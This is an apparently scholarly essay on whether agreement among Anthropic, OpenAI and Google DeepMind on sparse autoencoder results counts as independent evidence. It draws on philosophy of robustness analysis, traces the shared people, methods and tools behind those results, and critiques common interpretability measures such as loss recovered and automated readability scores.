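Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to robustness analysis as a whole. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, sets out their argument as three cases: biologists may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. Agreement guarantees a true result only if at least one model is true, and biologists use robustness analysis because all their models are simplified. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis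 as Explanatory Reasoning*, reports that Orzack and Sober also argued that models with a common biological assumption are not independent. Levins replied that he had never meant agreement to replace observation, which guides the choice of the common assumption and later tests the predictions.

Weisberg defends a more limited claim, that agreement between models helps to identify a conditional statement: if a system has the structure that the models share, then, other things being equal, it will behave in a certain way. For instance, a pesticide that kills both predators and prey raises the number of prey relative to predators. This holds in a very simple model, in one that limits the prey population, and in one that limits how much each predator can eat. For Weisberg, confidence that the statement applies to real animals comes from how well this kind of mathematics has described nature in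 the past. Applying it to particular animals also requires showing that they have the structure the models share.

The SAE labs all ran experiments on real language models, but they started from the same idea, that activations are sums of a few feature directions. If that idea is right, we would expect readable latents. Finding them supports the idea only to the extent that we would not expect them if it were wrong.

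### Illusory robustness

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explains the appeal of using multiple methods. If each of *m* methods has a probability *p* of misleading researchers, and their failures are independent, the probability that all of them fail is *pᵐ*. Three such methods that each fail 30% of the time will all fail together only 2.7% of the time. But researchers may wrongly assume that the failures are independent, which leads to what Wimsatt calls illusory robustness.

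His main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. Biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of it, and almost all implied that it would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles in the laboratory and found that it was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection working in the opposite direction.

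Wade reexamined the twelve models and found five assumptions that many of them shared. Every model used at least three, and five models used them all. Each assumption was unrealistic and made group selection look weaker. One was that groups differ in how long they survive but not in how fast they produce new groups, even though differences in reproduction have a far greater effect on selection.

Some of the people who built these models were sympathetic to group selection and others were sceptical. Wimsatt thinks they shared habits of simplification, such as treating a group as no more than a collection of individuals. Their opposing views did not protect the field from a common error. An experiment that did not rely on the models exposed it.

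### What a shared flaw does to the odds

A calculation shows how much a shared flaw can matter. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Let H be the hypothesis that the latents match features of the language model, and suppose that H starts with a probability of 0.5. A lab succeeds if it finds readable latents. Success is certain if H is true and has a probability of 0.3 if H is false. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H after some evidence E:

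P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E if H) / [P(H) × P(E if H) + P(not H) × P(E if not H)]

For one successful lab, this is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.77

If three labs succeed and their errors are independent, the chance of all three succeeding under a false hypothesis is 0.3³, or 0.027. The probability of H rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.027) = 0.97

Now suppose that, if H is false, there is a 0.25 chance of a flaw that makes every lab succeed. Each lab's overall chance of success under a false hypothesis is still 0.3, so its chance when the flaw is absent, *s*, has to satisfy

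0.25 + 0.75 × s = 0.3

which makes *s* about 0.067. The chance that all three labs succeed under a false hypothesis is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.067³ = 0.2502

and the probability of H is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2502) = 0.80

| Successful labs | Probability of H, independent errors | Probability of H, possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.80 |

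Each lab is equally reliable in both columns, but in the right-hand column the labs tend to be wrong together. Adding labs there can't raise the probability that the hypothesis is true above 0.80, because a false hypothesis has at least a 0.25 chance of producing unanimous success, however many labs test it.

A single test by another method could raise the probability that the hypothesis is true more than any number of extra labs could. Suppose a true hypothesis is certain to pass the new test and a false one has a 0.3 chance of passing, whether or not the labs share a flaw. A pass would then raise the probability from 0.80 to 0.93. A more specific result would also help. If the result had only a 1% chance of appearing when the hypothesis is false, one lab's success would raise the probability to 0.99.

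Two results have confirmational independence if their possible errors have separate causes, which makes a common mistake an unlikely explanation for their agreement. Schupbach gives a formal definition from the philosopher Branden Fitelson, in which one result supports the hypothesis by the same amount whether or not the other is already known. In a numerical example, each new success multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 3.3 when the errors are independent. If the results may share a flaw, the first success still multiplies the odds by 3.3, but the second multiplies them by only about 1.2 and the third by about 1.01.

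### Exceptions to the rule

However, varied evidence is not always stronger. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) compares two positive readings from one instrument with one positive reading from each of two separate instruments. Each instrument is either perfectly reliable or useless, and a useless one gives positive readings at random.

In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5 and makes a prediction that comes true 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. An instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a useless one gives a positive reading 20% of the time. Two positive readings from the same instrument raise the hypothesis's probability to 0.80, while one positive reading from each of two instruments raises it only to 0.77. A useless instrument would seldom give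 two positive readings in a row, so the second reading from the same instrument is also evidence that the instrument works. The probability that it is reliable rises from 0.20 to 0.76, compared with 0.46 for each instrument when there are two.

If *r* is the chance that an instrument is reliable and *a* is the rate at which a useless one gives positive readings, two instruments are better in this set-up whenever

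2 × (1 − a) × (1 − r) < 1

So separate instruments win if they are fairly trustworthy to begin with, or if useless ones give positive readings most of the time.

Bovens and Hartmann also found that an additional positive result can make a hypothesis *less* likely. This can happen when an instrument is probably useless and, if useless, nearly always gives positive readings. When it gives a positive reading for a second, different prediction, researchers should suspect that it would do so for anything. If the predictions are weak tests of the hypothesis, this suspicion can outweigh the support from the readings. An interpretability score that rated almost any latent highly would have the same problem.

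But if SAEs go wrong, the failure is probably systematic rather than random. A fault in what an SAE is trained to do would push every run in the same direction, so a long run of successes with one method would be no sign that the method works. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that varied evidence regains its advantage when unreliable sources are systematically biased rather than random. Even then, making partly independent sources more independent does not always strengthen the support they provide.

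### Ruling out rival explanations

Complete independence may be too strict a requirement. Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that one prominent defence of robustness analysis relies on a kind of independence that models can't feasibly have. Schupbach thinks scientists often don't need such independence, and gives the early history of Brownian motion as an example.

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant moving in water. He wondered whether their unusual size and shape were responsible, so he tried pollen from other plants, which moved too. The cause could still have been some vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved.

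These experiments were far from independent, because they had almost everything in common and a problem with the water or with the way Brown suspended the particles could have affected all of them. Yet each was useful because it eliminated an explanation that the earlier ones had not ruled out. On Schupbach's account, a new result helps when the favoured hypothesis strongly predicts it and a remaining rival predicts that it won't happen. When the two explanations can't both be true, how much the result helps depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it explained the earlier results.

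In the calculation with the shared flaw, nearly all the remaining doubt about H after three successes comes from the possible flaw, so a success from a fourth lab using the same method would barely change the probability of H. If a test were certain to fail if the flaw were present and certain to succeed if H were true, a success would raise that probability from 0.80 to over 0.99.

By the middle of 2024, the labs had studied enough different models and designs to rule out that readable latents were a quirk of one small model or a by-product of the L1 penalty. But text is full of recognisable patterns, and perhaps any method that breaks activations into a few parts will find units that match some of them, whether or not the model uses those units. This would explain readable latents at all three labs just as well. Anthropic's steering experiments are only partial evidence against this explanation.

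### Replication and confirmation by other means

Replication uses the same method on a new case, such as another company's language model, to test whether a result is stable. Confirmation by other means uses a method with different weaknesses to test whether the accepted explanation of the result is true. Coko draws a similar distinction in Perrin's case, between results that stay the same when researchers change the experimental setting and results that independent procedures agree on.

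A stable result can still be misleading. Schupbach mentions the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure that appeared in early electron microscope images of bacteria. It turned out to be an artefact of how researchers had prepared the samples. Any number of laboratories could have replicated the finding by preparing their samples in the same way, but researchers had to change the preparation to discover the mistake.

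Brown learned a great deal from small changes to a single method in his experiments, so the line isn't sharp. How much a replication is worth depends on the claim. Agreement among three labs is good evidence that SAEs trained on large language models produce many readable latents, because that is a claim about what the method does. To show that the latents are the units the models compute with, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the method being right.

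### Four questions for the evidence

The philosophers' cases suggest four questions about any agreement over SAEs.

1. Were the assumptions separate? The group-selection models agreed because they had the same unrealistic assumptions built in. For SAEs, the assumptions to look for are that features are directions and that only a few are active at once.
2. Was the method separate? Changing the sparsity rule removes some possible sources of error, but it leaves in place the practice of rebuilding activations from a learned dictionary.
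3. Were the measures separate? If every team judges success with the same kind of score, a fault in the score can make every team look successful.
4. Were the people separate? Researchers who move between teams, advise one another or use the same code can carry a mistake with them. Some of Perrin's procedures had separate histories, which made this less of a worry.

Whether the teams share people probably matters least on its own. The group-selection modellers were varied and still made the same mistakes, while a single team can test its own result with a different method. Shared staff and tools matter mainly because they make shared assumptions, methods and measures more likely.

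Negative results need as much scrutiny as positive ones. If two teams find that SAEs fail at a practical task, but both used the same SAEs and the same kind of test, a fault in the SAEs or the test could explain both failures.

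## Who borrowed what: citations, people and tools

Most of the contact between the SAE teams is publicly documented in citations, acknowledgements and author lists. Researchers in this field credit each other generously, so it is possible to trace in some detail who learned what from whom. The three labs started from nearly the same method, and its main ideas are older than any of the labs.

### From images to words

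SAEs descend from sparse coding, which describes data as a sum of a few elements from an oversized dictionary. Gao and colleagues trace the idea to Mallat and Zhang's 1993 work on signals. Three years later, Bruno Olshausen and David Field found a way to learn the dictionary from natural images, without labels. The learned elements resembled the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to, so vision researchers could check a dictionary against real cells. Interpretability researchers adopted the method but have nothing comparable to check their dictionaries against.

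Others applied sparse coding to language. Arora and colleagues (2018) used it to find structure in word embeddings, and Subramanian and colleagues did something similar with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021 Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer language model. Bricken and colleagues, who list these precedents, note that Yun's dictionary was undercomplete. It had fewer elements than the stream had dimensions, which is too few to undo superposition. Olshausen also commented on Anthropic's 2023 paper before it was published.

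### The interim report of December 2022

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed three ways of dealing with superposition: build models that don't have it, use dictionary learning to find the hidden features afterwards, or combine the two. A few months later, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture, an AI safety company, published early results on the second option in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The paper starts from Anthropic's findings and cites Olshausen and Field for the method.

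Sharkey and colleagues made artificial activations by adding up a few directions at a time from a known list, which had twice as many directions as the activations had dimensions. They trained a simple SAE on these activations, with one hidden layer and an L1 penalty, and measured how closely its directions matched the list. The SAE recovered nearly all of the listed directions when the penalty was in the right range. This surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well and still learn the wrong directions.

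The team then tried a small six-layer language model. They had no list of the model's features to compare with, so they relied on indirect signs, such as whether SAEs of different sizes learned the same directions. These signs differed so much from those for the artificial data that the team couldn't tell whether the SAE had found the model's features.

The standard of success changed soon afterwards. In the summer of 2023, a group that Sharkey supervised repeated the artificial experiment and moved on to small language models. By July they were scoring latents with OpenAI's new automated interpretability test. An SAE in the original experiment succeeded if it recovered the right directions, but from then on an SAE trained on a language model succeeded if people or other models could describe its latents. This was a sensible change, since the right directions in a language model aren't known,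 and all three labs later used some version of the new standard.

### Two papers a few weeks apart

The group's paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), appeared in September, a few weeks before Anthropic's. Latents from the residual stream scored higher on the automated test than raw coordinates, random directions and directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and was almost gone by the last one.

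Bricken and colleagues called this a "parallel investigation" and were pleased that so many of the findings agreed. A member of the outside team listed the differences in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). Anthropic studied the neurons of a one-layer model it had trained itself, while the outside team studied the residual streams of two open models with 6 and 24 layers. Anthropic trained its SAEs on 8 billion tokens, and the outside team used about 10 million. The outside team also used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, while Anthropic kept them separate. Finally, the outside team did not try to revive dead latents, as Anthropic did.

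But both teams used a single wide hidden layer, ReLU and a sparsity penalty, and judged the results by inspecting them and by using OpenAI's test. Both also studied language models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, so patterns in that text could explain why both found readable latents.

Both teams followed Conjecture's lead on method, according to *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, though its author did not know how directly Conjecture's interim report had inspired Anthropic. Anthropic's contribution statement names Trenton Bricken as the person who first built SAEs there and argued for using them. Conjecture thanks Bricken for comments on the interim report, and *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, from June 2023, mentions that Bricken had also replicated it. So the main advocate of SAEs at Anthropic knew the report well. Conjecture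 may also have drawn on Bricken's work, since an appendix to the report tests an idea from a 2022 paper by Bricken and colleagues. Anthropic's paper credits Sharkey's group with concentrating on SAEs when Anthropic was still treating them as one option among several.

In a later review of the interim report, Sharkey guessed that it had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. If so, Anthropic would soon have arrived at SAEs without the report. The two results would still not be independent, because both teams would have been following the same suggestion in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

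The two teams also read each other's drafts. Cunningham and colleagues thank Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper, for feedback, and Anthropic thanks four of the five outside authors. The outside paper also thanks Leo Gao, Henk Tillman and Jeff Wu, who went on to write OpenAI's SAE paper, and Arthur Conmy, a joint first author of Google DeepMind's Gated SAE paper. Some of the people who later wrote each lab's SAE paper had discussed the outside team's experiments or commented on its drafts nine months before OpenAI's paper appeared.

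The 2023 papers are best described as two applications of one method. They used separate code, different models and different layers, so a programming error or a quirk of one model is unlikely to have produced the readable latents. However, a fault in the method itself could still have affected both papers.

Bricken and colleagues offer some evidence from other methods. They compared their latents with units reported by other researchers and found a similar German detector in the outside team's work, which used the same technique. More usefully, they found a French latent resembling one that Gurnee and colleagues had found with probes, which are trained on labelled examples. They also found latents for Australia, Canada and Africa that "vaguely" mirror the region neurons Goh and colleagues had found in models of images and text, but nothing clearly like that team's emotion neurons. Even here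 the people overlapped, since Neel Nanda co-wrote the probing study and Gabriel Goh is an author of OpenAI's SAE paper. But a probe and an SAE can go wrong in different ways, so a match between them is better evidence than a match between two SAEs. The comparison is weakened because the Anthropic team picked out the matches informally from thousands of latents.

### Borrowing between the labs in 2024

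OpenAI and Google DeepMind both built on Anthropic's work. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues took their baseline SAE from Anthropic's 2023 paper and their rule for counting dead latents from the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, which came out only 16 days before their own. They also tested their design against DeepMind's Gated SAE, which was less than two months old.

The OpenAI team used two approaches to scaling laws. One, finding the lowest error an SAE can reach with a given amount of computing power, came from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024, part of a series of informal research notes. The team called this approach "arguably unprincipled" because an SAE with more latents has more ways to describe an activation, so it reaches a lower error more easily, though its latents may be no better. In the second approach, they trained each SAE until it stopped improving.

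Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a collection of short notes in April 2024 and said that Anthropic's notes had inspired it. In several of them, the team tested Anthropic's advice. In January Anthropic had proposed "ghost grads", an extra term in the loss meant to revive dead latents. The DeepMind team found that ghost grads worked less well than resampling, an older method that resets dead latents during training. Ghost grads became competitive once the team scaled the extra term by the proportion of dead latents, but the team saw no strong reason to switch.

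They also tried some of Anthropic's suggestions from February and adopted only one, setting the training parameter beta1 to zero. This parameter controls how much each adjustment of the weights depends on earlier ones. The recipe Anthropic published that same April sets beta1 to 0.9 and uses neither ghost grads nor resampling. The labs were evidently reading each other's work closely, but they were not simply copying one another's settings.

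For the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took their baseline and their two main measures, L0 and loss recovered, from Anthropic's 2023 paper. They also chose a one-layer model as one of their test cases because it was the closest comparison to Anthropic's. The improvement they reported for Gated SAEs is easy to interpret because they used Anthropic's measures, but a flaw in those measures would affect both labs' results.

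OpenAI's team relied less on the shared measures because one of them, loss recovered, can hide a large drop in performance. Its largest GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2% on that measure, even though the reconstructions reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Anthropic also borrowed a procedure from OpenAI for its automated interpretability scores. OpenAI had developed the procedure for neurons, and six of the nine people who wrote OpenAI's SAE paper had worked on it. By 2024, some of the procedure's inventors were warning that it rewards overly broad descriptions.

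In 2024, OpenAI and DeepMind both tried to stop the L1 penalty from shrinking latents' activations. Both labs credit Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey with pointing out the problem, and Anthropic mentions their work as a possible fix. Sharkey had already predicted the effect in his review, where he added that private correspondence had confirmed it. Sharkey, an outside researcher who had helped start this line of work, therefore also influenced what the labs tried to improve.

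### Where the labs differed

The new sparsity rules came from outside these groups. OpenAI took TopK from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. DeepMind adapted its gate from a component of other neural networks, and the name JumpReLU comes from a 2019 paper on defending networks against deliberately misleading inputs. Anthropic kept the L1 penalty. A member of the outside team wrote in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the design of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs was "almost identical" to what both 2023 teams had used eight months earlier.

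The labs used different sparsity rules and studied different language models and layers, so it is unlikely that the readable latents were a side effect of the L1 penalty or a peculiarity of one company's model.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have discovered one training technique independently. Both found it useful to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and Gao and colleagues describe Anthropic's version as concurrent. If the two teams did arrive at it separately, that is mild evidence that the technique works, but it has no bearing on whether latents match features.

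### The people

In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time jobs worldwide, 17 of them on its own team. The field was so small that people who worked on SAEs at one lab were bound to know those at the others, and several of them changed employers.

Author lists make it possible to date many of these moves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists its authors' current affiliations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the DeepMind post on disappointing SAE results in March 2025.

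| Person | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | Led the outside paper of September 2023 | Wrote for Anthropic's April 2024 update and co-wrote its Claude 3 Sonnet paper in May |
| Neel Nanda | Co-wrote Anthropic papers in 2021 and 2022 | Commented on Anthropic's 2023 paper as an outsider; at Google DeepMind by April 2024 |
| Callum McDougall | Co-wrote the Claude 3 Sonnet paper in May 2024 | Co-wrote DeepMind's post of March 2025 |
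| Jeff Wu | A core author of OpenAI's SAE paper in June 2024 | At Anthropic by January 2025 |
| Jan Leike | Co-wrote OpenAI's SAE paper | Left OpenAI in May 2024, before the paper appeared, and joined Anthropic later that month |

Only the earlier moves between labs can help explain the labs' agreement in 2024. Leike joined Anthropic after the Claude 3 Sonnet paper was out, and Wu and McDougall changed labs later still. These three moves show how small the field is, but they happened too late to affect the results by spreading the method between labs.

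Cunningham's move to Anthropic matters more. Cunningham led the 2023 outside paper, which was the best candidate for an independent check on Anthropic, and was writing for Anthropic within about seven months. By August, Cunningham had also co-written Anthropic's note on evaluating whether latents are interpretable. The outside paper and the Claude 3 Sonnet paper therefore shouldn't be counted as results from two unconnected groups, though the 2023 paper is no less reliable, since it came before the move.

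Bricken and colleagues published Nanda's replication alongside their paper and introduced Nanda as an external researcher. Nanda had trained an SAE on an open one-layer model and found that "the core results of this paper seem to replicate". Nanda did not accept everything in the paper, though. More than half of the latents in the replication fired extremely rarely, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction, which Nanda couldn't interpret. By the following April, Nanda had co-authored DeepMind's first SAE work, and so helped set the direction of a rival lab's programme.

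Some of the researchers worked together before the labs began their SAE work. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Shan Carter wrote *Zoom In*, an essay on understanding neural networks through their parts, and they published together again in 2021. Olah and Carter later co-wrote Anthropic's SAE papers, and Goh co-wrote OpenAI's. Cammarata worked on OpenAI's method for explaining neurons and commented on Anthropic's 2023 paper. In 2024, Bricken gave feedback on a draft of OpenAI's SAE paper, and the OpenAI team discussed the work with Olah, Nanda, Cunningham and Sharkey.

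Mentorship is harder to trace. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with established ones, supported Cunningham during the work on the outside paper, and Sharkey supervised the project. This is a documented route by which one person's approach reached a new team, but it is not evidence that MATS shaped the work of OpenAI or DeepMind. Any links between those labs and the programme would need separate documentation.

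### Shared software

Three public tools made SAE research much easier for people outside the labs. TransformerLens, which Nanda created, is a library for reading and changing a language model's activations. SAELens is a library for training and studying SAEs, and Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can type in a sentence and see which latents fire.

A shared software bug is a weak explanation for the labs' agreement, although a bug in a popular library could spread through dozens of papers. Using a public library requires access to a model's weights, which outsiders did not have for Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. Anthropic's team built its own infrastructure, and Google DeepMind's team had to develop its own tools for JAX, the programming framework it used. Conjecture's original code was proprietary, so the first people to replicate its results had to write their own code from scratch.

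The teams shared more in how they looked at latents. In the Gated SAE study, DeepMind's raters used an open-source visualiser, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked them whether they could explain a latent's behaviour, particularly on the text that activated it most strongly. Anthropic also published displays of the text that activated each latent. Looking mainly at a latent's strongest activations can hide a mixture among the weaker ones, and this habit can spread even between teams that share no code.

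### Is the borrowing harmless?

Much of this borrowing is ordinary science. A researcher with a new SAE design has to compare it with the existing one, and the comparison is clearest if as little else as possible changes. If OpenAI and DeepMind had each invented their own baseline, it would be harder to tell what TopK or the gate had improved. The citations and acknowledgements are signs that researchers were open about what they borrowed, and they give no reason to suspect misconduct.

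The borrowers were also critical. OpenAI's team criticized a scaling method and a popular measure, and DeepMind's team found that ghost grads underperformed. In his replication, Nanda argued that the encoder and decoder should have separate weights, whereas the outside team had used shared ones. Sharkey, who had more reason than most to defend SAEs, wrote in the same review that they probably don't learn the most functionally relevant features.

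A rival company also has something to gain from showing that a competitor's method fails. DeepMind had borrowed heavily from Anthropic but still published its own negative results in 2025, which is the best evidence that shared origins did not prevent criticism. Nanda and McDougall, two of the people with ties to Anthropic, were co-authors. Shared tools may even have helped expose the method's weaknesses. Smith and colleagues mention that typing an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia brings up latents without clear explanations.

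The labs' rivalry is a good defence of the people involved, but a weaker one of their agreement in 2024. Rivalry gives a lab a reason to show that its own SAE has lower error than a competitor's. It gives much less reason to question the idea of SAEs, in which each lab had invested. Almost all the criticisms from 2023 and 2024 fit this pattern, since they concern penalties, dead latents and scoring. DeepMind's team eventually asked whether SAEs were worth using at all, but only after the lab had released hundreds of them. Smith and colleagues said they did so because they and much of the field had put a great deal of energy into SAEs without knowing how well they worked, so their motive was to reassess their own investment rather than to expose a rival.

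Openness also makes it harder to count the labs' results as independent evidence. A team that reads its competitors' monthly notes can avoid their mistakes, but it is also more likely to adopt their assumptions. The joint authorship of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows both effects. Its 29 authors include current staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Sharkey and Wu, and it devotes a section to the weak theoretical foundations of current ways of breaking networks into parts. People from rival labs could therefore agree on the flaws in these methods as readily as on their strengths.

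### How well documented each overlap is

The evidence is strongest for shared assumptions. The interim report, both 2023 papers and the labs' 2024 papers all describe activations as sums of a few directions, and most cite *Toy Models of Superposition* or Anthropic's later work to justify this. DeepMind's researchers relied less on superposition being true, but they still looked for sparse sums of directions.

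The shared method is almost as well documented, since OpenAI and DeepMind both say their baseline came from Anthropic. Both labs use new sparsity rules, so the overlap is smaller than it was in 2023, when two teams used nearly the same SAE.

DeepMind took its two main numerical measures from Anthropic, and both labs used versions of OpenAI's automated test. OpenAI developed several measures of its own, so its paper is the most independent of the three in its choice of measures.

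The labs clearly have personal connections, but it is uncertain how much these influenced their findings. No document shows that a lab reached a conclusion because of whom it had hired, and several of the moves came too late to affect the results. Shared software is the weakest explanation for the labs' similar results. The effect of using similar measures is the easiest to investigate, because anyone can apply those measures to an SAE known to be meaningless and see whether it scores badly.

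## Whether the shared measures can tell real features from random ones

A good score is evidence that an SAE has found real features only if an SAE without them would score worse. Simple arithmetic reveals weaknesses in some of the common measures. To find weaknesses in others, researchers had to run random controls, in which they built a deliberately meaningless version of the method and scored it in the usual way.

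### Loss recovered

OpenAI's largest GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss but reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with 10% as much computing power. Both figures are correct, but they measure the same damage on very different scales.

For example, suppose the untouched model has a loss of 2.00. Setting the residual stream to zero wipes out nearly everything the model has computed so far, so the loss might rise to 12.00, about as bad as guessing at random among 160,000 tokens. A score of 98.2% then means that the SAE adds 1.8% of the 10-point gap, or 0.18, which brings the loss to 2.18. But language models improve slowly with extra training, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute might well have a loss of 2.18 too. A much worse SAE that raised the loss to 3.00 would still score 90%.

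The fault lies in the yardstick, and the comparison with training compute that Gao and colleagues preferred largely fixes it.

A second problem also affects explained variance, and a better yardstick would not solve it. Researchers usually plot reconstruction quality against L0, and the labs competed on this trade-off in 2024. Karvonen and colleagues, who built the test suite SAEBench, call a good trade-off necessary but not sufficient. One reason is feature absorption. Suppose a model represents both "mammal" and "pig". An SAE with a latent for each needs both to be active whenever a text mentions a pig. It can use only one by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent and keeping the mammal latent off for pigs. The reconstruction is just as good and L0 is lower, but the mammal latent no longer fires on every mammal. In practice, a latent for words that start with S might fire on 95%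 of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Larger SAEs generally scored better on loss recovered and readability but had more absorption. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns several levels of detail at once, had much less absorption than TopK but reconstructed activations slightly less well, so a lab choosing between the two by reconstruction alone would have picked TopK.

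### Readability scores

Broad explanations get automated interpretability scores that are too high. An explanation's recall is the share of the latent's firings that it predicts, and its precision is the share of its predictions that are right. Gao and colleagues point out that OpenAI's original score depends far more on recall than on precision, which is why "fires on 'stop'" scored well for the "don't stop" unit. The problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

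The choice of test passages can have the same effect. Suppose a latent for "don't stop" fires in one passage out of 2,000, while the word "stop" appears in one out of 200. If the latent is explained as firing on "stop", the explanation is wrong nine times out of ten when it predicts a firing in ordinary text. But a judge who uses it to sort 50 passages in which the latent fires from 50 random ones in which it doesn't would have an expected accuracy of over 99%, because all of the first 50 contain "stop" and probably none of the others do. The test would need near misses, such as passages about a bus stop, to catch the mistake.

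Average scores can also mislead. Researchers usually pick latents at random and weight them equally, so a latent that fires on a third of all tokens counts the same as one that fires once in a million. Smith and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, imagine an extreme SAE in which most latents each detect one particular pair of neighbouring tokens, while the few others do all the reconstruction and are uninterpretable. If 98,000 pair detectors score 1 and 2,000 uninterpretable latents score 0, the average is 0.98. But if those 2,000 are active on every token, almost all the latents active in a real sentence are uninterpretable.

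That SAE would be easy to spot from its L0, but milder cases are harder. In DeepMind's JumpReLU study, at most about 79 of the SAE's latents were very frequent, too few to affect the average score. But 79 latents that each fire on at least a tenth of tokens supply about eight of the latents active on a typical token, which is a lot if L0 is 50.

Smith and colleagues found no clear pattern in the plain average scores. When they weighted each latent's score by how often it fires, SAEs with more active latents per token were mostly less readable. At every level of sparsity, latents that fired more often tended to be harder to explain. The team recommends reporting both averages. It also altered the JumpReLU penalty to discourage frequent latents, which removed most of them with little loss in reconstruction quality. But the researchers warned that training might have split each frequent latent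 into several rarer ones that were just as unreadable.

### SAEs trained on random language models

An SAE can get a good readability score from a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia, a family of open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

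- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights
- a similar random model that kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers
- the model as it stood before any training
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never gave the same input twice

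The noise-fed version was a check on the test itself, since its activations say nothing about the text.

The open model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE. It then saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the latent fired on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

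In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise-fed version stayed near chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and random models. Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison because a random model predicts text very badly whether it runs on its own activations or on reconstructions.

Relative to the trained version, the random versions scored lower in the smallest models than in larger ones. This agrees with a control in Anthropic's 2023 paper, in which the automated score clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. So Anthropic had checked for this problem, but a one-layer model turned out to be a poor guide to larger ones.

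The examples suggest an explanation. In a fully randomised model, one latent at layer 20 fired on the token "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a firm called Stark Raving Solutions. In an untrained model, another fired on "trainers", whether the word meant coaches, medical training devices or running shoes. A random network still carries information about which token it has received, and a latent that tracks one token is easy to describe and predict, even if the model has learned nothing about concepts such as bridges or sarcasm.

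Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that separated trained models from random ones. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across different tokens in the passages where it fired most strongly. The entropy is zero if the latent fires on a single token, and ln *n* if it divides its activity equally among *n* tokens. Entropy rose with depth in trained models, as latents became less tied to particular words, but tended to stay low in random models. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations, whereas in its random versions, latents that fired on a wider range of tokens generally had worse explanations. The average readability score did not show these differences between trained and random models.

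Why would a random network produce such tidy latents at all? One possibility is that the input is already made of sparse parts. If an activation is a sparse sum *x = Dz*, then multiplying it by random weights *W* gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is the same sparse sum with different directions. Another possibility is that random layers create sparse structure of their own. In small experiments, passing inputs through a random network made them easier to describe sparsely, even when the inputs were pure noise. Heap and colleagues found some support for both ideas and did not decide between them. On either account, a sparse and readable breakdown of activations is no proof that training put the structure there.

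They don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. They cite a study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is a special case because words are rare and meaningful before any network processes them.

### Synthetic data with an answer key

To find out whether high explained variance means that an SAE has found the right features, researchers need data whose features they know. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. They used 32 directions per dimension, compared with two in Conjecture's more successful 2022 experiment. The higher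 ratio is closer to the ratio of latents to dimensions in SAEs for real models.

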